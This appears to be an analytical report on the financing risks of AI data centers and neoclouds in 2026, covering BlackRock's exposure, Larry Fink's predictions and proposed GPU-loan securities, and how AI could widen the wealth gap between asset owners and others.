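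Musk wrote on October 25 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He exaggerated, since Nebius had borrowed from Citibank eight days earlier. He also had an interest in the claim, because SpaceX competes with neoclouds to rent out chips and had just borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs. But he was right that lenders were separating strong borrowers from weak ones. Feeley reports that life insurers, which are among the main lenders to data centers, must hold about nine times as much capital against a bond rated single-B as against one rated A-minus.

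High-yield (junk) bonds made up about 46% of the roughly $80 billion of data center bonds sold in 2026 by late October, up from 24% in 2025. Neoclouds and other weaker borrowers had therefore come to rely more on junk bonds just before this kind of borrowing became expensive. It was probably still expensive in early December. CoreWeave's junk bonds still yielded about 15% in November, and on December 4 even Oracle's bonds, which still had an investment-grade rating, yielded not much less than CoreWeave had paid in June. Despite the high yields, a neocloud with good contracts could still find secured loans.

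### Nscale's unbuilt data centers

The British neocloud Nscale has some of the largest contracts in the industry and very little revenue. It filed an updated prospectus for its New York share listing on November 12. The figures below come from *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

| Nscale | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | 0.31 |
| Net loss, January to September 2026 | 1.69 |
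| Debt, end of June | 0.14 |
| Debt, end of September | 5.5 |
| Active contracts | 6.4 |
| Active and signed contracts | 105.8 |

Only 6% of Nscale's contracted total is active. Contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, worth $103.4 billion, make up nearly all of that total (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Both customers can probably pay, so the main risk is that Nscale cannot build what it has promised them.

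Anthropic's contract with Nscale is worth up to about $44.6 billion. Nscale needs at least $30 billion more to build the campus for it, and lenders had not committed the money. That amount is about 100 times Nscale's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another tenant signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew in the summer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. The full campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents.

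Nscale warned in its prospectus that it needs more financing for 2027, according to the German report *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026). The lack of funding does not make Nscale insolvent. It has not yet spent most of that money, and if it never raises it, the company will probably end up smaller or be sold. The danger grows once Nscale has ordered equipment and started building with only part of the money in hand, because it would then owe suppliers and lenders for a data center that could not yet earn rent.

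Nscale's planned share sale was meant to supply some of that money. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* identifies the missing data centers as a weakness of the offer. Nscale was also relying on Nvidia. In September, Nscale arranged more than $3 billion in convertible financing (money that can turn into shares), including $2 billion committed by Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed, and venture investors expected Nvidia to make fewer such deals.

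### Prepayments, guarantees and growth

Companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, came under financial pressure while demand was growing. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, writes that the research firm GlobalData found revenue had more than doubled at both CoreWeave and Nebius. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, an American neocloud, in 2026. Martina Raveni, an analyst at GlobalData, cautions that "a large revenue backlog is not cash", because the companies must first spend tens of billions of dollars, most of it borrowed, to deliver what they have sold.

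Customers have begun to provide some of that money. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its cash from operations, and expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. At Nebius, about 70% of second-quarter deals included prepayments covering 50% to 60% of the related capital expenditure, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026).

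In the earlier example with the five-year contract, suppose the customer pays $50 million at the start and $15 million a year afterward, for the same total of $125 million. The neocloud needs to borrow only $25 million, so its repayments fall from $19.8 million to $6.6 million a year and its spare cash rises from $5.2 million to $8.4 million a year. The customer takes on more of the risk, because if the neocloud fails, the customer may have to claim its prepayment as a creditor.

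Larger companies also guarantee some of the industry's obligations. In 2025 Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of the neocloud Fluidstack's lease payments to TeraWulf, which let TeraWulf borrow more cheaply to build the data centers. The same year, Nvidia agreed to pay through April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in an arrangement initially worth $6.3 billion. Feeley reports that Nvidia has since guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations behind OpenAI's leases in Ohio.

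CoreWeave's $6.3 billion agreement is valuable but equals only about 13% of its debt. Nvidia's support also depends on its own sales, which would fall if neoclouds stopped buying chips. Investors were already asking in October how many neoclouds Nvidia could support, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. Google's guarantee should be more reliable in an AI slump because most of Google's revenue comes from advertising.

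### Which neoclouds are safest

A neocloud is safest if its customers are creditworthy and have signed contracts that last longer than its loans. It also helps if customers pay in advance, if no large loan is due soon and if the company has already secured most of the money it needs for construction. A neocloud that doubles its revenue by borrowing more also becomes more dependent on lenders, so rapid growth by itself is not a good sign.

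Of the four companies, Nebius looks the safest. Its customers pay for an unusually large share of its equipment in advance, and in October it could still borrow at a far lower rate than CoreWeave's bonds offered. It also assumes a shorter life for its chips than CoreWeave does, so it reports its profits somewhat more cautiously. Its main weakness is the bridge loan, because if AI companies still found it hard to borrow in the summer of 2027, Nebius might have to replace the loan by selling shares cheaply or borrowing on poor terms.

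CoreWeave has the largest business and excellent customers in Microsoft and Meta, but it has the most debt. Luis Alvarado, a bond strategist at the Wells Fargo Investment Institute, called its balance sheet "relatively bad" compared with other neoclouds. It could save cash by building less, although it would still have to deliver the capacity it has promised. It also depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying and lenders refused new loans at the same time, CoreWeave would be the most likely of the four to default.

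Nscale has less debt to repay but has hardly begun to build, so its future depends on money that investors have not yet promised. Lambda has a strong customer in Anthropic, but it too will probably need a lot of capital to fulfill the contract. Both were preparing to sell shares in early December. GlobalData expects neoclouds to raise money more easily if those offerings succeed, and more of them to merge if the offerings fail.

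None of the four appears to have defaulted or filed for bankruptcy by early December. On November 23, Kulp (2026) still treated a neocloud's failure as hypothetical in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*. Musk put the number of neoclouds at more than 200, so a few small ones may have closed quietly, but they would be too small to count toward Fink's prediction.

### What would be left after a default

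A neocloud has more to sell after a default than a model developer does. Experts whom Kulp interviewed expected a restructuring in which the chips and data centers kept running under new owners. Customers might notice little, though one expert warned that any who had to move would struggle to find capacity elsewhere. If only one of the entities that own chips defaulted, its lenders could take over the chips and the contract while the parent company survived. That would not count under either test of Fink's prediction.

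Feeley expects the electricity connection to keep its value better than the chips. He points out that US power projects completed in 2025 took a median of 61 months to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. That figure is for power plants, so it is only a rough guide to how long a new data center would wait. But a site that already has power is valuable to a buyer in a hurry.

Core Scientific's bankruptcy supports his view. The company mined bitcoin and had borrowed against its mining machines. It filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022, after the price of bitcoin collapsed. It handed more than 27,000 machines to one lender to settle a debt of about $39 million, or roughly $1,400 per machine. Core Scientific kept its sites and their power connections, left bankruptcy in January 2024, and within months was leasing space to CoreWeave.

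However, Core Scientific owned its sites, while many neoclouds lease theirs. If one of these neoclouds defaults, the landlord keeps the building and usually the power connection. The lenders are left with the chips, the customer contracts and a lease, which they may have to keep paying if they want to continue renting out the chips.

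## Who would bear the losses, and what BlackRock has at stake

The lenders who take over a failed neocloud's chips may lose less than most others with money in the company. For example, an imaginary neocloud had a stock market value of $30 billion before its troubles began. Its separate entities have borrowed $25 billion against chips and customer contracts. The parent company owes $15 billion to bondholders, $8 billion to landlords and $2 billion to suppliers, none of whom have collateral. When the company fails, the chips and contracts are worth $22 billion, and the parent has another $5 billion of assets.

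| Billions of dollars | At stake | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Bondholders | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Landlords | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Lenders against chips | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Suppliers | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Shareholders bear more than half of the $53 billion loss. The lenders whose loans are secured by chips lose 12 cents on the dollar, and the parent company's other creditors lose 80 cents. If the parent had guaranteed the chip loans, those lenders could also claim their $3 billion shortfall from it, and the other creditors would lose about 82 cents on the dollar instead of 80.

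Landlords fare worse than the table shows, because US bankruptcy law limits what they can claim when a tenant drops a lease. They can claim rent for roughly 15% of the remaining term, with a minimum of one year's rent and a maximum of three. A landlord with 13 years left at $100 million a year loses $1.3 billion of expected rent, but can claim only about $195 million and would collect $39 million of that. The landlord also gets the building back, which is valuable as long as sites with power are scarce.

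A power company can't move a substation that it built for one data center. If the data center closes, the company's other customers may have to pay for the substation through their bills. Ohio's regulators addressed this in 2025 by making new large data centers in one utility's area pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A bankrupt neocloud may not be able to pay this minimum, so a utility also needs collateral.

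### Who stands behind the lenders

Much of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. The funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, and often borrow more from banks. Suppose a fund has $10 billion from investors and $5 billion from a bank, and has put $1.5 billion of it into the imaginary neocloud's chip loans. The fund would lose $180 million, or 1.8% of its investors' money, and the bank would lose nothing.

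If instead 60% of the fund's loans went to AI companies and those loans lost 40% of their value, investors would lose $3.6 billion, more than a third of their money. The bank should still get its $5 billion back, but it would probably lend less to similar funds just when they needed the money.

An insurer can get into trouble before a borrower misses a payment. Insurers must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a downgrade can force them to raise money or sell the bonds. If many sell at once, the price falls further.

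### When a model developer fails

Model developers owe most of their future payments to suppliers rather than lenders, so a failure would spread mainly through contracts. If OpenAI failed, its shareholders would lose first. Oracle would then lose the customer behind almost half of its order book, so Oracle's bondholders could lose money even though they never lent to OpenAI. Nvidia would have to cover some of the unpaid rent on the Ohio leases it has guaranteed.

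Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips, as it did with Nscale. Suppose a chip maker invests $2 billion in a neocloud, which borrows $8 billion and spends all $10 billion on the chip maker's chips. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chip maker earns $7.5 billion on the sale. If the neocloud fails soon afterward, the chip maker writes off its $2 billion and is still $5.5 billion ahead, while the lenders have $8 billion of loans secured by used chips.

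Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's own money comes back as sales. In this example, lenders face the larger danger if they take the supplier's investment as evidence that the neocloud is sound. A guarantee moves losses from the lenders to the supplier. Nvidia has both invested and given guarantees, so it would lose more in a slump than the example suggests.

### Debt held in separate companies

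In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to own Hyperion, a very large data center in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The company sold about $27 billion of bonds, and BlackRock reportedly bought more than $3 billion of them. Meta rents the site for four years at a time and may leave at the end of any term. If Meta leaves early on and the site is worth less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference, up to a limit.

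This keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet, but the bondholders still rely mainly on Meta. A separate company protects its parent from losses only to the extent that the parent has not promised to cover them. The Federal Reserve's estimate of about $3 trillion in commitments at seven companies is useful partly because it includes such guarantees.

Hyperscalers can also sell buildings they own and rent them back. In November 2026, a data center trust run by the investment firm Blackstone paid $5 billion for a 75% stake in 13 of Amazon's AWS data centers, according to *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres in a $5bn Blackstone deal* (Dina, 2026). Amazon gets cash now in exchange for paying rent later, and the trust's investors take on the risk that the buildings will be hard to rent when the leases end.

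### What central banks and the IMF have estimated

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. That was almost 8% of all private credit, up from less than 1%. The bank expected the total to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. It also found that AI companies paid private lenders about the same interest as other borrowers, even though share prices implied extraordinary growth. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much. By October, bond investors at least were charging CoreWeave much higher interest.

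Most savers are more exposed to falling share prices than to losses on AI loans. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, with half in US shares and 5% in private credit. If a third of its US shares are in large technology companies and those fall by 40%, the fund loses $6.7 billion. If 8% of its private credit is in AI loans and those lose 40% of their value, it loses $160 million, about a fortieth as much.

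In January the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth in 2026 by 0.4 percentage points, from 3.3% to 2.9%, a slowdown well short of a global recession. A larger fall could do much more damage. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former second-in-command, calculated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion.

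The Bank of England was more concerned about borrowing. In December 2025 it cited industry forecasts of more than $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, about half of it funded from outside the companies, mostly by debt. These estimates all predate the credit squeeze of autumn 2026, but the Federal Reserve's November report, with its warning about high share prices, came after it.

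### What would contain a failure, and what would spread it

A single bankruptcy would probably stay contained if customers kept using the chips, because the lenders could then collect rent instead of selling the chips in a hurry. Hurried sales would hurt other companies by lowering chip prices. If prices fell by a fifth, a neocloud that had borrowed 75% of its chips' value would owe 94% of their new value, and few lenders would refinance that loan.

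Trouble can also spread through shared customers. Oracle and CoreWeave both depend on OpenAI, so lenders who hold both companies' debt are less diversified than they appear. A failure caused by a large customer that stopped paying would be much more worrying than one caused by a single company's construction delays.

How quickly investors can withdraw their money also matters. In May, Fink appeared at the Milken Institute's annual conference with Bruce Flatt, chief executive of the investment firm Brookfield. Their host, the financier Michael Milken, recalled that Silicon Valley Bank had bought seven-year debt with money it borrowed overnight. According to the Milken Institute's transcript, Fink and Flatt each said that less than 1% of the assets they managed could be redeemed quarterly.

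That is reassuring about private credit, because a fund whose investors cannot withdraw their money does not have to sell its loans in a panic. But Fink's figure cannot include BlackRock's exchange-traded funds, which hold about $6 trillion, because investors can sell those on any trading day. Such sales could push down share prices, though they would not bankrupt a company that did not need to raise money.

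### BlackRock's AI investments

BlackRock mostly invests other people's money, so in a slump its clients would lose capital and BlackRock would lose fees. Those fees depend on the fund. Its main fund that tracks the S&P 500 charges 0.03% a year, or about $7.6 million on $25.2 billion. A private infrastructure fund charging a typical 1.25% would bring in $315 million on the same sum, plus a share of any profits.

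The $25.2 billion is the size of the latest flagship fund at Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock bought in 2024. Fink (2026) writes in *Larry Fink's 2026 Annual Chairman's Letter to Investors* that it is the largest amount clients have ever put into a private infrastructure fund. The fund invests in infrastructure generally, so only part of it depends on AI.

The AI Infrastructure Partnership is a more direct bet. BlackRock formed it with partners including Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI and the state investors of Kuwait and Singapore later joined, and that the partnership planned to invest up to $30 billion of equity. Borrowing could raise the total to $100 billion, according to 中财网's *贝莱德财团400亿收购数据中心 追加50亿扩AI产能* (2026), a Chinese news item. Several of the partners sell chips to data centers or use the computing power,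 so the partnership partly involves companies investing in their own customers and suppliers.

The partnership's first deal was to buy Aligned Data Centers, which it agreed to do in October 2025 and completed in July 2026. It bought all of Aligned's equity together with MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners, according to Telecompaper's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP complete Aligned Data Centers acquisition*. Funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie, along with their co-investors, sold Aligned at a valuation of $40 billion including debt (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). The buyers then committed another $5 billion for expansion.

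Aligned has 51 campuses with more than 6.4 gigawatts of built and planned capacity. The $40 billion price works out to about $6 billion per gigawatt, a tenth of what Fink says a complete one-gigawatt data center costs. The price is low partly because much of the capacity is unbuilt, and partly because tenants usually supply the chips. BlackRock's clients have therefore bought mainly sites and power connections, which should keep their value better than chips if a tenant fails.

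BlackRock also lends. It paid $12 billion for the private credit firm HPS, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Hauls in $205 Billion as Private Assets Accelerate* (2025). BlackRock announced that the deal closed on July 1, 2025, and added $165 billion in client assets. That total covers lending of every kind, so it does not measure exposure to AI. In 2026, BlackRock also took on about $10 billion of high-grade and infrastructure debt mandates for insurers, according to StatementDog's *貝萊德 (BLK) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of BlackRock's second-quarter earnings call.

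Private investments came to $663 billion in autumn 2025, about 5% of the assets BlackRock managed. The company wants to raise $400 billion for private markets by 2030. By then, it also wants private markets and technology to supply at least 30% of its revenue, which it hopes will exceed $35 billion. The AI build-out is one of the few opportunities large enough to absorb the $400 billion.

BlackRock's largest exposure in dollars is through index funds. Fink said in May that the firm was among the three largest shareholders of almost every hyperscaler. An index fund holds whatever is in the index, so the fund's managers cannot sell a company's shares even if they expect trouble.

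BlackRock's two roles can conflict. Fink said that a few years ago he had breakfast with a hyperscaler's chief executive and asked about its data centers, "Why do you own these?" He argued that they returned about 15% a year, less than the company's other businesses, and so lowered its return on equity. Selling them could help the hyperscaler's shareholders, including BlackRock's index funds, while giving BlackRock's infrastructure funds assets to buy. In such a sale, a higher price would benefit the index funds' clients at the expense of the infrastructure funds' clients.

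### What Fink said after March

Over the rest of 2026, Fink talked less about companies that might fail and more about obstacles to building. In May he said he expected a shortage of capital as well as of chips and power, and that private credit would supply much of the debt. He also expected investors to trade futures in compute, which are contracts that set a price now for computing power bought later. When Flatt estimated it would take $10 trillion to "rewire the world", Fink repeated the figure and said it was for the United States alone.

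In July Fink told CNN that electricity was the most significant constraint on AI, according to IANS's *AI's biggest challenge is power, says BlackRock CEO* (2026). In a CNBC interview that month, excerpted in Grabien's *BlackRock's Larry Fink*, he said his worry was that the country could not build fast enough, "not a bubble." He also said he got "frightened" when states proposed to stop construction. New York became the first state to do so that month, with a one-year halt to environmental permits for new data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to Benzinga's *BlackRock CEO Larry Fink Warned of an AI Power Crunch*.

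On October 14 Fink told CNBC that if the country had some sort of moratorium on AI data center construction, "we will be in a recession" (Faridi, 2026, *BlackRock's Larry Fink Warns That Halting AI Data Center Construction Could Trigger…*). The interview came three weeks before the midterm elections, while opposition to data centers was growing (Stenlund, 2026, *Blackrock-vd:n*).

The warning is plausible for an abrupt national halt. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, roughly 2.3% of US economic output, and the economy normally grows by about 2% a year. But they spend some of that abroad and import many of their chips, so only part of it adds to US output. A ban on new permits would also let builders finish the sites already under way. New York's one-year order could not cause a national recession by itself.

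Fink repeated the warning in an interview with the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* after the Democrats won the midterms. This time he said that stricter AI regulation "could" bring a recession, according to 凤凰网's *贝莱德CEO警告：若加强AI监管，美国经济或陷衰退* (2026), a Chinese summary published on December 1. The interview probably took place before that date, because *블랙록 CEO "美, AI 규제 강화하면 경기 침체에 빠지게 될 것"* (오, 2026) reported the same warning in Korea on November 19.

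He also told *Nikkei* that the United States alone was $7 trillion to $9 trillion short of the investment it needs for AI. That equals 10 to 12 years of the four hyperscalers' spending at the 2026 rate. The summary gives no period or method for the estimate, so it is hard to check. The estimate also depends on how much building is assumed to be necessary. If customers wanted half as much compute as expected, part of the missing investment would not be needed.

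### Securities backed by chip loans

As a remedy, Fink proposes turning loans on AI chips into securities, as banks already do with car loans and mortgages. He described the plan in the October interview, according to 金融界's *贝莱德CEO：对数据中心的恐惧“基于错误信息”，要把 GPU 证券化做成15万亿美元市场* (2026). Start-ups need compute but have no credit rating, so lenders charge them a lot or turn them away. BlackRock is working with hyperscalers and chip companies to collect data on how long chips last. It hopes rating agencies will then rate securities on the chips' residual value, which is what they would still be worth after use.

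Suppose 100 start-ups each borrow $10 million to buy chips, and a bank pools the loans and sells $1 billion of securities in three classes. Investors in the junior class bear the first $100 million of losses in return for the highest interest. Those in the middle class bear the next $200 million, and those in the senior class lose money only if losses exceed $300 million.

| | Ordinary times | Severe slump |
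|---|---|---|
| Borrowers that default | 10% | 50% |
| Share of their debt recovered by selling chips | 60% | 20% |
| Total loss | $40 million | $400 million |
| Junior class ($100 million) loses | $40 million | $100 million |
| Middle class ($200 million) loses | Nothing | $200 million |
| Senior class ($700 million) loses | Nothing | $100 million |

If each start-up independently had a 10% chance of failing, half of them would almost never fail at once. The senior class could then get a high rating even though no borrower had one. But AI start-ups tend to need new investors at the same time, and their lenders would all be trying to sell similar chips, so defaults would probably coincide with low resale prices.

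Comparing chip loans to mortgages makes them look safer than they are. Government-backed agencies guarantee most American mortgage securities, so investors in those securities do not bear the losses when borrowers default. Houses can also gain value over a 30-year loan, while chips almost always lose value within a few years. However, chip loans are short, so borrowers can repay much of the money before the chips age if the lender sets a fast enough repayment schedule.

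The data on how long chips last would also need careful checking, because chip makers sell more if lenders believe that chips last, and hyperscalers report higher profits if they write chips off slowly. A rating agency would do better to rely on actual resale and rental prices, including those from a period when compute was not scarce.

金融界's headline predicts a $15 trillion market, but its article says only that the market would resemble the $15 trillion mortgage securities market. Chips are unlikely to support a market near that size soon. If the four largest hyperscalers kept spending at the 2026 rate for six years, with about 65% going to servers and similar equipment, all the equipment they owned at the end would be worth roughly $1.5 trillion after depreciation.

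Securities like these would spread losses among more investors, so a pension fund might lose a few million dollars where a single lender would have lost hundreds of millions. Investors could also see market prices, which private loans rarely have, and might notice trouble sooner. However, a struggling borrower can negotiate with five lenders much more easily than with hundreds of bondholders, and regulators would find it harder to tell who was exposed.

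Cheaper credit would also let weaker companies borrow more, so total losses in a slump could be larger even if each investor's share was smaller. A bank has less reason to lend carefully if it plans to sell the loans. US rules generally require the organizer of such a deal to keep at least 5% of the risk, which helps, but $50 million of exposure on a $1 billion pool may not outweigh the fees for arranging the deal.

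### How far to trust Fink

Fink admits in his letter that his belief in investing is "obviously shaped by my job". Almost everything he recommended in 2026 would bring BlackRock business. More construction creates assets for its infrastructure funds, a shortage of capital makes its clients' money more valuable, and it could charge fees for managing chip securities. If those securities entered the main bond indexes, its index funds would also buy them. These interests don't make his claims false, but the estimate of a $7 trillion to $9 trillion gap deserves little weight until someone shows how to calculate it.

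Fink's opposition to moratoriums does not serve BlackRock's interests in every respect. A ban on new data centers would stop Aligned from building its planned sites, but it would also limit supply, allowing owners of existing sites to charge more. BlackRock would probably still lose overall, since its growth depends on new projects.

The prediction of bankruptcies is not an obvious sales pitch, because clients don't usually invest with a firm because it tells them they will lose some of their money. BlackRock could gain from failures by buying good sites cheaply, and HPS might end up owning the data centers of companies that defaulted on its loans. But BlackRock would also lose money on those loans, and a serious slump would cut the value of its index funds. If a $1 trillion fund charges 0.03% a year, a 30% fall in its value would cost clients $300 billion and BlackRock $90 million a year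 in fees.

Still, Fink's prediction did little to harm his interests. He expected failures but described the hyperscalers, which are BlackRock's most valuable tenants and some of its largest shareholdings, as able to pay. At the Milken conference he praised 15- to 20-year leases with a "triple-A company", though S&P rates Oracle one notch above junk. He also predicted that each industry would have one to three winners and that many smaller firms would be forced to merge. An investor who believed this would avoid weak AI companies and finance data centers for strong ones, an investment BlackRock offers. Predicting that a hyperscaler would fail would have been much more clearly against his interests.

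## How AI could widen the gap between people who own assets and people who do not

If the strong AI companies succeed as Fink expects, their shareholders will become much richer. In his March 23 letter, he worried about people who own no shares in those companies.

### Fink's argument

Fink writes that new technologies create a great deal of value, much of which goes to the companies that build and deploy them and to those companies' investors. AI favors firms that already have data, infrastructure and capital, so the leaders pull further ahead. Since few people own much of these firms, Fink warns that most of the gains could go to those who are already invested and widen the wealth gap "if ownership does not broaden alongside it". He does not object to the leading firms' success in itself.

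He had given a similar warning at Davos on January 20, according to *BlackRock's billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism's next big failure* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said the early gains were going to the "owners of models, owners of data and owners of infrastructure", and asked what would happen to everyone else if AI did to white-collar workers what globalization had done to blue-collar workers. In the letter, he wrote that no one knows what AI will do to jobs, and made ownership the main issue instead. This argument is easier to defend because the wealth gap could widen even if nobody lost a job.

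But narrow ownership of shares widens the gap only if shares rise faster than the other things people own, chiefly houses. If every asset doubled in price, each household's share of total wealth would stay the same. Suppose one family has $10 million, 60% of it in shares, and another has $200,000, 10% of it in shares and the rest in its home. If shares rise by 50% and house prices don't change, the first family's wealth grows by 30% and the second's by 5%. The first family goes from being 50 times as rich as the second to about 62 times.

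### A dollar in shares and a dollar of pay

According to Fink's main figure, a dollar invested in the US stock market in 1989 has grown to more than 15 times the value of a dollar tied to median wages. Public data give roughly the same result. With dividends reinvested, the S&P 500 index of large US companies was worth about 40 times as much at the end of 2025 as at the end of 1989. Median weekly pay for full-time workers tripled over the same period, from $399 in 1989 to about $1,200 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Dividing 40 by 3 gives a ratio of about 13, and starting earlier in 1989 gives a higher one.

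| Shares bought | Dividends | $1 in shares becomes | $1 of weekly pay becomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1989 | Reinvested | $53 | $3 | About 17.5 |
| Middle of 1989 | Reinvested | $45 | $3 | About 15 |
| End of 1989 | Reinvested | $40 | $3 | About 13 |
| End of 1989 | Spent | $19 | $3 | About 6 |

So Fink's figure holds for someone who bought in the first half of 1989 and reinvested every dividend. Inflation does not change the ratio, because it reduces both sums by the same proportion. After inflation, the shares bought at the end of 1989 were worth about 15 times as much 36 years later, while median pay had risen by about 16%.

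Compounding produces most of the difference. Shares returned about 10.8% a year, while pay rose about 3.1% a year. At those rates, the ratio of a share investment's value to pay doubles in ten years and reaches 13 times its starting level after 36.

The figure also compares a one-time sum, the dollar left in shares for decades, with a rate, the dollar of pay that a worker receives again every week. Someone who invested a full year's median pay, about $20,700, at the end of 1989 would have had about $830,000 by the end of 2025, before taxes and fees. The same person could also have earned the median wage throughout those years and received almost $1.4 million in pay, though most of it would have gone on living costs.

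The comparison shows that a family with savings to invest in 1989 had an enormous advantage over a family that had only its pay. It doesn't show how many families were in either position, or why shares did so well. The gap between rich and poor households grew by far less than 15 times. The poorer half of American households held 3.5% of household wealth in 1989 and 2.3% in the second quarter of 2026 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*), a fall of about a third.

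Fink also writes that AI "threatens to repeat that pattern at an even larger scale". If he means a wider gap between share and wage growth, shares would have to outgrow wages by more than about 7.5% a year for decades. That is a lot to expect, since the Federal Reserve found in November that share prices were already high relative to earnings. A smaller difference could still widen the wealth gap considerably, because Americans now hold much more of their wealth in shares. Shares made up 46.7% of households' financial assets in 2025, up from 31.4% in 2007, according to FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

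### Who owns American shares

According to the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of all household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989. They also held about 51% of corporate equities and mutual funds. The richest 10% owned 88% of these shares and funds (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*). The bottom half owned 1.1% in the first quarter, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%*.

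| Households, by wealth | Share of all household wealth | Share of equities and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | About 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | About 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | About 11% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | About 1% |

The last column exaggerates how unequally Americans own the stock market. It leaves out shares in retirement accounts, the only shares many middle-class families have. It also includes privately held companies, as the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page explains, and these belong mostly to rich families. Even so, the bottom half would own only a small part of the market after any plausible correction.

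Fink's statement that roughly 40% of the population has no exposure to capital markets is about right, although the data count households, not people. In 2022, 58.1% of households held shares or bonds directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and 41.9% held neither, according to the SEC's *U.S. Households’ Participation in Capital Markets* (2025). Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reports that the share of families owning any stock has since fallen from 58% to 56%, so the excluded group is now closer to 44%.

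"No exposure" is slightly too strong for some of them, because the survey does not count traditional pensions as shareholdings. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares may therefore appear to have none. But these pensions usually pay a fixed amount, which would not rise if AI companies did well.

Wealth also varies widely among households that own shares. In 2022 the median holding among these households was $52,000, while the average was about $489,000, because a small number of them held very large amounts. A family with $5,000 of shares in a retirement account counts as an owner, but it would gain only $2,500 if share prices rose 50%.

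When share prices rose in the second quarter of 2026, household wealth grew by a record $12.8 trillion, and $10.7 trillion of that came from shares that households held directly or indirectly, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*. If the $10.7 trillion was divided according to the ownership shares in the table, each household in the richest 1% gained about $4.2 million and each household in the bottom half gained about $1,800. The true difference is somewhat smaller because the $10.7 trillion includes retirement savings. AI was not responsible for the whole rise, but it was a large part of what investors were excited about.

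### Four ways AI could widen the gap

AI can raise the share of income that goes to capital (the owners of businesses and other assets) and lower the share that goes to workers. For example, an insurance company might have $100 million a year to divide after its other costs, with $60 million going to wages and $40 million to its owners. If it then spends $10 million a year on AI that does work it used to pay $30 million for, its workers get $30 million and its owners get $60 million. The other $10 million goes to the AI supplier, which passes some of it on to its own staff and to companies that rent out chips.

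American workers' share of business output has fallen from more than 60% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the official data began in 1947. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI cannot have caused much of it. But the decline shows that workers' share can fall for decades without recovering.

AI can also concentrate profits in a few companies. Fink describes a "K-shaped" economy and gives the example of Walmart, which reached its highest valuation two weeks after the department store company Saks went bankrupt. Rogelberg reports that 34 AI stocks tracked by Morningstar rose 50.8% in 2025, while the S&P 500 returned about 18%.

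An ordinary saver with an index fund shares in those gains, because the fund owns the winners along with the losers. Concentration therefore widens the gap mainly by enriching people with a large stake in one winning company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, became $101 billion and $92 billion richer in 2025. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026).

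The gap widens further when AI companies stay private while their value rises. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Early investors gained less than 24-fold because Anthropic issued new shares in between, but they still made very large returns. Most small savers could not buy the shares until the end of that rise.

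Access of this kind is one reason rich people can earn higher returns. They can also wait out a slump. Fink writes that a dollar in the S&P 500 grew more than eightfold over the past two decades, but that an investor who missed the ten best days earned less than half as much. A BlackRock survey found that a third of Americans don't have $500 for an emergency, and a record number of workers withdrew money from their 401(k) retirement plans for emergencies last year. A family that has to sell during a slump may miss the recovery.

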